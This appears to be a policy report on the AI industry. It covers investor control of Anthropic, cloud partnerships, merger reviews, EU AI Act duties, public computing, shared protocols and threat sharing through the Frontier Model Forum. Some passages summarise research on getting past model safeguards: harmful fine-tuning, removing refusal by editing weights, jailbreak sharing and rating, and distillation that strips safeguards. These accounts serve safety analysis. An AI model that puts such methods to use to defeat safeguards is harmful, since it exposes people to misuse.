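These investors have large stakes in Anthropic but little control over it. Just before the company listed its shares in November 2026, it projected that Amazon would own 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). When the listing closed, Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought about $26.0 billion of further shares, which generally carry no vote, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The founders' company has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest can elect most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*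 (2026). The stake has still been profitable for Amazon, which booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on it in the first quarter of 2026 alone, Fortune (2026) reported.

The cloud companies have more influence as sales channels. Sales through their marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and were 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The marketplaces bill customers and pass on the money after taking a fee. All three cloud companies also sell competing models.

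The French developer Mistral made a much smaller deal with Microsoft, which in February 2024 invested €15 million, supplied computing power and began selling Mistral's models. Mistral stayed free to sell through other clouds. Its largest later backer was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of the company. ASML has no rival model to promote, so this kind of investor avoids some of the conflicts in the American deals, but Mistral still has to find its computing power elsewhere.

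### What the FTC worried about

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over internal documents, using a power to study markets without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The companies' evidence runs to September 2024. FTC staff anonymised much of it, so readers often can't tell which of the three partnerships had a particular clause. Staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

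FTC staff named three things to watch. Cloud companies might hold back computing power or skilled engineers from developers other than their partners, which economists call foreclosure. Developers might find it too expensive to switch cloud companies, because of spending commitments or because their software suits one company's chips. A cloud company might also use what it learns from its partner to compete with it. One cloud company could see its partner's API customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs.

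Since then, the first worry has eased for the biggest developers. Amazon funds two rival developers, and three clouds supply Anthropic. This is weak evidence about everyone else, since start-ups that never got the chips are unlikely to appear in any figures. The second worry has grown. Anthropic's reported commitment to Amazon has risen from at least $4 billion at the time of the study to more than $100 billion. Using several clouds makes it easier to move a particular job, but the developer still owes each provider what it committed to spend. The third worry is hard to judge because nobody has published comparable internal documents from the newer deals.

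Two FTC commissioners supported only part of the study. One of them, Ferguson (2025), stressed AI's potential to promote innovation and growth in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He became the agency's chairman three days later.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

Merger law normally applies when one company gains enough influence over another. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act on "material influence", which may fall well short of control. The European Commission can act only when there is a lasting change of control. Both also apply tests of size or local business, so an important deal can still escape review.

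Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the US start-up that made the chatbot Pi, tested these rules. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff. It also paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology, but bought no controlling stake.

| Deal | Authority | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | CMA, May 2024 | Not a merger | Microsoft gained no material influence |
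| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Not a merger | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft–Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Team and know-how together made a business, but a weak competitor |
| Microsoft–Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | No review | Member states withdrew their requests after a court ruling limited such referrals |
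| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Outside its powers | Too little UK revenue and too small a UK market share |
| Google–Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Not a merger | Google gained no material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | No new merger | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, which never grew into control |

After the Inflection decision, a company can no longer assume that it will avoid UK merger review by hiring a team and licensing its work. The OpenAI decision exposed a harder problem, which is that there may never be a good time to review a partnership that grows gradually. The CMA thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when few people saw OpenAI as an important business. By the time the CMA looked at the partnership, it needed to find that this influence had increased to control, but OpenAI was becoming less dependent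 on Microsoft.

All of these decisions predate the current contracts. The Amazon–Anthropic decision depended partly on a UK revenue threshold of £70 million, which Parliament has since raised to £100 million. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, so less than 1% of its sales would need to be in Britain to meet the new threshold. A new investment that gave Amazon more influence could therefore face review. Authorities can also challenge individual clauses under separate rules on agreements between competitors.

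### Renting a model

The 40-person firm accepts standard terms under which the developer sets a usage policy, may monitor requests for abuse, and can suspend a customer or retire a model the customer depends on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to use the models' outputs to train competing models. The cloud partners negotiated for the right to do so, but a small firm has little to offer in exchange for it.

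A firm that wants a more specialised model can pay a developer to fine-tune one. The firm uploads examples, such as doctors' questions paired with good answers, and the developer trains a customised version and runs it on its own machines or a partner's. The weights stay on those machines, so if the firm changes supplier, it can take its examples but not the customised model.

Fine-tuning can also damage the safeguards the firm expected the model to have. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, undid much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it too, but less. The model is old and developers have since added checks, but the firm should still repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning.

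### Project Glasswing

Developers sometimes withhold a model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking software than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

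Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. Several partners were Anthropic's investors and suppliers, but a stake in the company wasn't necessary. Rijo found no Apple stake in the filing.

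Choosing organisations whose software runs almost everywhere makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people quickly. A 40-person firm benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software it uses, but it couldn't run the model on its own code. Most hospitals were in the same position. A security start-up had more to lose, because its competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had a tool it couldn't buy. Anthropic chose the participants itself, so it also decided which organisations would be at that disadvantage.

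How much the outsiders lost depends on how good the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is a stronger reason to keep the model from attackers than to think that defenders without it were badly exposed. The restriction was also short. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2. An application process is fairer to small firms than a list of partners if firms without large security departments can qualify.

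### What the developer must tell the next firm

In the European Union, a small firm doesn't have to rely wholly on the developer's goodwill. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum:

- what tasks the model is for, and which uses the developer accepts
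- its architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to connect it to a product
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected it

The list leaves out safety test results and the developer's record of accidents, which the hospital firm would probably find more useful than the number of parameters. The developer also doesn't have to provide this documentation for a model released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

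Under Article 25, a firm that adapts a general-purpose system for a use the Act classes as high-risk becomes the provider of the new system, with a provider's duties. The original supplier must then cooperate with that firm and give it the necessary information and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such a change. A developer can therefore avoid some of this work by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

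Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The 40-person firm can cite this requirement when it bargains for error rates on drug doses. The European Commission's AI Office can publish voluntary model terms.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a small firm responsible for the underlying model as well. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm usually takes on that responsibility only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and no 40-person firm will come near that with a frontier model.

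Contracts often shift the cost of failure the other way, towards the smaller firm. Under their standard terms, developers commonly promise little about accuracy and limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the hospital firm pays $200,000 a year for its model and has to meet a $2 million claim over a wrong dose. Under such a limit, it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the fault began in the model. It would have to insure the rest or persuade the hospital to share the risk. The Act's duties to inform don't change the limit, but a firm that knows a model's weaknesses can design around some of them.

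### Help now, dependence later

Most small firms gain so much from these deals that refusing them makes little sense. A firm of forty people can't train a frontier model or monitor for new attacks around the clock, but it can pay for API access to a developer that does both. When the developer fixes a flaw, every customer is protected. The firm still needs its own checks, because a flaw the developer misses leaves all its customers exposed.

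A deal with a cloud company gives a small model developer capital and chips that it may not find elsewhere, apart from public computing facilities. FTC staff found that some partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but couldn't tell how they compared with the discounts other big customers negotiate privately. The discount alone is therefore a poor reason to accept exclusivity, and access to scarce computing capacity is a better one. A developer can ask for that access without giving the cloud company rights to its outputs or customer data.

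Firms that use models can switch suppliers more easily than the developers that train them. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to business customers that commit to a minimum spend for several years. Such an offer is risky for the 40-person firm because open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a firm that signs for three years may be paying for a model it could have replaced within months. If the firm keeps its test cases and fine-tuning examples in a form that works with any supplier, it can find out what switching would cost before it signs.

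## Shared computing, open models and common technical standards

A contract between two companies works when each has something the other wants, but most small firms have little that a cloud company or frontier developer needs. They can often get more from shared resources. Governments buy computing time for firms that couldn't afford it, rival companies hand a common protocol to a neutral body, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use. However, the firms that use these resources don't necessarily have any say in how they are managed.

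### Public computing in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing time, data and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. It relies mainly on supercomputers that federal agencies already fund, plus contributions from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF will pay $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national portal, coordinate the suppliers and train users.

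According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a team applies by sending a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants hear within three months. Successful teams have 12 months to use their computing time and must make their research products openly available.

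Start-ups and small businesses can apply to the program if they have federal grants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The review criteria give them no priority over universities. The 40-person firm with the hospital assistant would therefore first need a federal grant, then a research project it was willing to publish.

Companies that supply resources have more influence than the people who use them. Every supplier has a representative on the matching committee. Users will get a forum and ways to send feedback, which is much weaker than a committee seat. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners, which is sensible if a partner might compete with them.

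The private contributions are also less dependable than the public machines. In January 2026, the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all paused. The cloud company Voltage Park is giving a million hours on H100 chips, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. That equals about 114 chips running for a year. Despite the pauses, NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch, and Bruch puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900.

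### AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its 19 "AI factories" are supercomputing centres that also offer training and expert help, and they are a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

EuroHPC gives small firms much better terms than NAIRR does. According to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland, AI start-ups and other small and medium-sized AI firms use the machines free for innovation, while larger companies can pay for what they use. Industrial users can get up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the time (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The host country has its own share, so if EuroHPC holds half the time on a supercomputer, it can give industry at most 15% of the total.

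A beginner can get a small allocation within two working days. For medium-sized jobs, EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU hours (one hour on one AI chip) over three months, enough to run 23 chips continuously, with approval within four working days. Projects that need more go through a competitive evaluation and can last up to a year. The 40-person firm, if it is in an eligible country, could fine-tune and test a model this way, but it would need other machines to serve hospitals every day.

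The EU now wants up to seven gigafactories, which would be several times larger. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU cover up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the countries involved must at least match its contribution. A consortium of companies and investors pays the rest and the running costs. The public share of computing time is proportional to the public share of the money. In the current call, the public money is a promise to buy computing time, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

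Small firms and scale-ups (young companies that are growing fast) can use the EU's share of computing time free for their own innovation. Public bodies and EU-funded research projects also get free time. The regulation sets no minimum for small firms, but it requires EuroHPC's board to correct any significant imbalance between types of user. Each country manages its own share, so a firm's chances of getting time may also depend on where it is based.

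Most of the money is still uncertain. The plan is to raise €10 billion from public sources and €20 billion from private investors (DW, 2026). In the first phase, the EU would provide €100 million each for four medium-sized gigafactories and €200 million each for three large ones, or €1 billion in total. EuroHPC's preliminary figures imply another €4 billion in the second phase, but that depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, points out that the gigafactories will still use American chips.

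Small firms will have almost no control over these sites. Under EuroHPC's June briefing, a bidding consortium must have an average turnover of at least €200 million a year and recent experience of building and running AI data centres. A small firm could join a larger bidder but couldn't realistically bid alone. The public body that oversees each site has one representative from the European Commission and one from each paying government. It must approve major changes of ownership or purpose, but users have no seat on it. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, tried to influence the choice of sites by writing to EuroHPC's board (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026).

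Big cloud companies are in a stronger position because, under the briefing's terms, they can become anchor customers and keep operational control of the capacity they buy. A gigafactory meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign companies could therefore rent much of its capacity to them.

Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. Bidders for the medium-sized ones have until 4 February 2027, because some governments need more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites should start operating within 18 months of selection, so none is likely to open before the second half of 2028.

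### Public machines and one frontier training run

How much could these machines do? Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. This is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, and the newest models may well have used more. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during training. The run therefore takes

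5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million H100 hours.

Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 H100-class chips in NAIRR's federally supported systems. Older Nvidia chips add the equivalent of about 440 more, based on peak speed, for a total of about 1,800. This total excludes some specialised processors.

Horizon, a new supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), will add to the computing power that researchers share. Its first 4,000 Blackwell chips are working, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), and each is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility* describes the facility that houses Horizon as a key part of a future National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), although researchers in other sciences will use it too.

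| Machines | H100 equivalents (approximate) | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's federally supported chips, January 2026 | 1,800 | 22 years |
| Horizon's first 4,000 chips | 9,000 | 4.4 years |
| JUPITER in Germany, the largest EuroHPC machine | 24,000 | 20 months |
| The EU's 17% of a large gigafactory | 17,000 | 2.3 years |
| A whole large gigafactory | 100,000 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, December 2025 | 1.7 million | 9 days |

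These times assume the machines do nothing else, which never happens on a shared system. NAIRR's chips are also spread across several centres, so they couldn't efficiently train one model together. NAIRR was closer to the frontier when it began. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated its capacity in 2024 at about 5,000 H100s, enough in theory to train GPT-4 in 64 days. But 87.5% of that capacity came from a single supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024.

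Public computing is much more useful for smaller jobs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a 50,000-hour Fast Lane award on H100s could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing time. The gigafactory regulation also lets the EU give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models and are chosen in a Europe-wide competition. That may help small firms more than dividing the same time among thousands of them, if the resulting models are good enough to use.

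### Who controls a shared protocol

Companies can also share the technical rules that let their products work together. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside data and tools. The 40-person firm can write one MCP connector to a hospital's drug database and use it with models from several developers, which makes switching between them cheaper. But as long as Anthropic controlled MCP, its rivals had to trust it not to change the protocol to suit its own products.

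In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files with instructions for coding agents working on a particular piece of software. Block contributed goose, an open-source agent.

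A Linux Foundation entity holds the name of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which prevents a member from passing off its own version as the official one. An open licence covers MCP's code and specification, so anyone can copy them and develop a separate version if they dislike the foundation's decisions. Anthropic can still contribute to MCP but can't take back control of it.

Members pay to join at platinum, gold or silver level. The eight founding platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A governing board decides on the budget, new members and new projects. In the Linux Foundation's usual model, each platinum member appoints someone to the board, while the lower levels elect a few representatives, so a small firm at the lowest level shares its representation with other members. The companies on the board also compete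 with one another, so competition law limits what they can agree on.

Money has less direct influence on the protocol, because each project makes its own technical decisions. MCP's maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer has to sponsor it, and the lead maintainers can veto it. When the project moved to the foundation, the lead maintainers worked at Anthropic. An engineer from a small firm could become a maintainer in time, but large companies can pay people to do this work full time, which a firm of 40 people usually can't afford. A small firm's best protection is probably its right to keep using a copy of the code.

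MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, published version 1.0 of AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and other models evaluate the answers. Half of the 24,000 prompts are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. Most of the grades are based on a comparison with a reference built from small open-weight models. A chatbot graded "good" did about as well as the reference, but it may still not be safe enough for use in a hospital.

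AILuminate saves a small developer the cost of writing its own general safety test, and the developer can join the working group that designs it. But a firm that makes AI for hospitals still has to test its model's answers about drug doses itself. Large developers also benefit because their models get a safety grade that buyers can recognise, so it matters commercially who chooses the test's categories and reference models.

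The Coalition for Secure AI pools security advice and publishes free guidance on subjects such as checking where a model came from and limiting what an agent can do. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others started it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Outsiders can contribute to the technical work, but sponsors have the seats on the governing board. The guidance is useful to firms without a security team, even if large companies wrote most of it.

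### Open weights as cooperation without a contract

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can adapt the model to new tasks or compress it to run on cheaper machines without negotiating a deal. The original developer can then learn from what they publish. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small reasoning models built on the work of two competitors, Meta and Alibaba. It made them by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, which were available under public licences, on outputs from its own larger model.

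A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps the customised weights, which it could not do with a closed model. It can also keep using the same version for years, which helps if a hospital using the model has to repeat its safety checks after every change.

Releasing a model's weights removes safeguards that depend on the developer running the model, such as blocking dangerous requests or withdrawing a faulty version. The refusals built into the model are also easy to remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Editing the weights to remove this pattern made the model comply with harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities. Criminals can do this as easily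 as researchers, and the risk grows as open-weight models become more capable.

In October 2026, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, The Next Web reported. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a small firm running the model itself needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. If each chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the firm would pay about $29,000 a month even with no customers. Most small firms would do better to pay a cloud company that runs the model for many customers, but they can choose among competing hosts.

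A large company might give a model away because it sells the computing power needed to run it. Amazon released Ergo in December with free weights, and it can make money when customers run the model on its cloud. This is a reasonable bargain for both sides, but outsiders can influence Ergo only by changing the version they have. They have no say in the next version and no guarantee that there will be one.

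### A CERN for AI

Some researchers want governments to go further and build advanced AI together in a public laboratory. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share machines that most of them could not afford alone. The proposals differ mainly in what the laboratory would do and who else could still build advanced AI.

- The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). It would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI with money from governments and companies, at a cost of €30–35 billion in its first three years.
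- Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, discuss a narrower project. Safety researchers from many countries would get large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly. Member states would ban the development of the most advanced AI everywhere else.

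One argument for the first two proposals is that a public laboratory could fund the safety research that each developer leaves to the others. It could also give universities and small firms models that don't depend on any one company's plans. Only the third proposal aims to end the race between developers. A public laboratory that competes at the frontier could even make the race more dangerous, since adding competitors raises the risk in most of the models of AI races.

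Cost is a serious objection to the European plan, which would need about three times as much public money as the whole gigafactory plan. Governments have yet to secure most of the gigafactory money. The European Commission's own pilot scheme, RAISE, began in November 2025 and had €107 million, about 0.3% of the think tank's estimate. RAISE connects existing researchers rather than building a new laboratory.

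The gigafactories also suggest how long a new laboratory might take to set up. The European Commission announced its plan for them in April 2025. EuroHPC had hoped to open the bidding in February 2026, but did so at the end of July and has since extended the deadlines. The machines will probably start running more than three years after the announcement, and a new laboratory would also have to recruit staff and train a model. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, it could spend years building something that small firms can already download. This would be less of a problem for a laboratory that concentrated on safety research, because it wouldn't need the best model in the world to produce useful results.

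Security is harder for AI than for particle physics. CERN publishes its results, but a laboratory with a frontier model would have to protect the weights from theft, including by spies working for its own member states. Strict security would slow the work and keep out many of the researchers the laboratory was meant to help. Ho and colleagues say their safety project could face a related problem, because companies may refuse to share their models for security reasons. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models they need to study.

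Governments would also have to agree on how to divide votes. At CERN, richer countries pay more, but every member state has one vote. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, look instead to the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies set up in 1964, where votes were allocated by investment and the United States began with more than half. A country paying for most of an AI laboratory would probably insist on a similar system, which would give small countries access but little influence. Small firms would have no vote under either system and would have to rely on their governments. They could still benefit greatly if the laboratory published its models' weights, but member states would be less likely to allow this for more powerful models.

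## Sharing threats and testing results among developers

A public AI laboratory would take years to build, but rival developers can warn each other about dangers now. If a developer discovers a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same prompt may well work on other companies' models. If the developer tells its rivals, they can block the prompt before a criminal finds it. But the warning takes staff time and reveals a weakness to competitors, and the developer can't be sure they will warn it in return.

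The largest American developers exchange warnings about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models directly.

### Who belongs to the Forum and who pays

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Under the conditions in the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside safety research, take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its work for at least three years.

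A developer can meet the capability condition without having the best model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed models, so a smaller developer with a model that good could plausibly qualify.

The money may be harder to find. Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, which had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Split equally among six members, that would be $500,000 each, two and a half times the $200,000 a year that the 40-person hospital firm in the earlier example pays for its model.

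In August 2026, the Forum still had the same six members. They did not include SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops Grok, or any smaller firm, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. These gaps weaken protection for everyone, because an attacker can choose a model on which a known jailbreak still works.

The Forum also runs the $12 million AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023. Its first two rounds of grants gave about $9.2 million to 23 recipients. One recipient, SecureBio, built a test that developers, regulators and academics can all use, with 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The fund helps address the free-riding problem, but it is very small, since Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $12 million in about an hour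 at their run rate of August 2026.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). The Forum's board consists of representatives of the six companies, so the developers are now closer to decisions about funding research that could embarrass them.

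### The March 2025 agreement, step by step

All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data)
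- **Threats:** attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might be responsible and what technical traces they leave
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously

The virus jailbreak would pass through roughly these steps:

1. The developer that found the jailbreak decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary, so the developer can also keep quiet.
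2. The information has to fit one of the three categories. A jailbreak does, but the developer's prices and sales plans do not.
3. The developer shares the prompt confidentially, under legal and technical arrangements that the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.
4. The other members receive it. The Forum wants it to reach the teams that build safeguards, since they can act on it.
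5. Those teams use the prompt for permitted safety purposes only.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of information shared among members. A member warned about a prompt could test its own model with it, train the model to refuse it, or watch for users who try it. The member could not use the warning to make its model better at biology in general, or to tell a rival's customers that the rival is unsafe.

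The Forum has publicly described steps 3 to 5 only in general terms. It hasn't said whether a lawyer reviews each submission, whether the sender can stay anonymous, or what happens to a member that misuses a warning. It also mentions no duty for members to fix the weaknesses they learn about. A member could therefore receive the virus jailbreak, decide that other work is more urgent, and leave its model exposed without breaking any published Forum rule.

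### What the members have shared

Members had "successfully shared" all three kinds of information by February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, questions that a scientist or an attacker might ask. Three months later, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

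Outsiders can't check any of this because the Forum did not say how many warnings were sent, how quickly they arrive or which companies send them, and it gave no example of a weakness that a member fixed. It has to keep effective jailbreaks secret, but it could publish summary figures without helping attackers. The number of warnings each year, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the share of warnings that led to a fix would show whether the agreement has much effect.

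It also matters how evenly members contribute. Suppose each of the six finds one jailbreak a year, and that the finder loses 1 point by sharing it while each company that receives the warning gains 2. If everyone shares, each member gains 10 points from the other five warnings and loses 1, for a net gain of 9. A member that only listens gains 10. If the others notice, they can threaten to stop sharing with it, which makes contributing the better choice. Members may be able to see who contributes, but the public can't tell whether all six companies are cooperating or two are supplying most of the warnings.

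In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It has since released a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale combines four scores: how much ability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another leaves the same jailbreak for later. Anthropic had already published its own draft scale in July 2026.

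The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is open to public comment until 21 December 2026. It quotes representatives of every member except Meta and names no new members. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, small firms will also benefit, because they can use the scale without joining the Forum.

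### Where sharing stalls: distillation

Members have found it much harder to cooperate against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Much distillation is harmless. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that developers commonly use it to create training data, and that researchers can generally use it if they don't build a commercial rival to the original model. But in February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence of Chinese developers distilling American models on an industrial scale, in violation of the terms of service. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the new model has open weights, anyone can then misuse it.

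Each company sees only its own part of a campaign that targets several developers. Suppose a laboratory opens 300 accounts with each of three developers and sends the same questions to all three models. Each developer sees 300 customers with similar interests, who might be students on the same course. If the developers compared records, they would see the same questions reaching all of them from the same networks.

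The Center for a New American Security, a think tank cited by Just Security, suggests that developers compare details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. If two companies find the same hash in their records, they can tell that they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. But even slight rewording changes a simple hash, so a careful attacker could avoid a match, and companies would need the other signs as well.

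In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that members had been cautious even about discussing ways to spot such campaigns. "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it," he said, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). He gave competition law as the reason. He also asked the government for clear guidance on what companies can share, and on distillation in particular (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

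Competition law should, for good reasons, treat this case differently from the virus jailbreak. The obvious way to stop distillation is to close accounts. According to Menlo, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for models that businesses use through an API in 2025. If all three refused the same customer, it would lose access to most of the leading closed models. The 40-person firm could end up on a shared blocklist by mistake, for instance because it sends thousands of similar drug questions whenever it tests its assistant. A fair system would need to give the firm the reason for its listing and a quick way to appeal.

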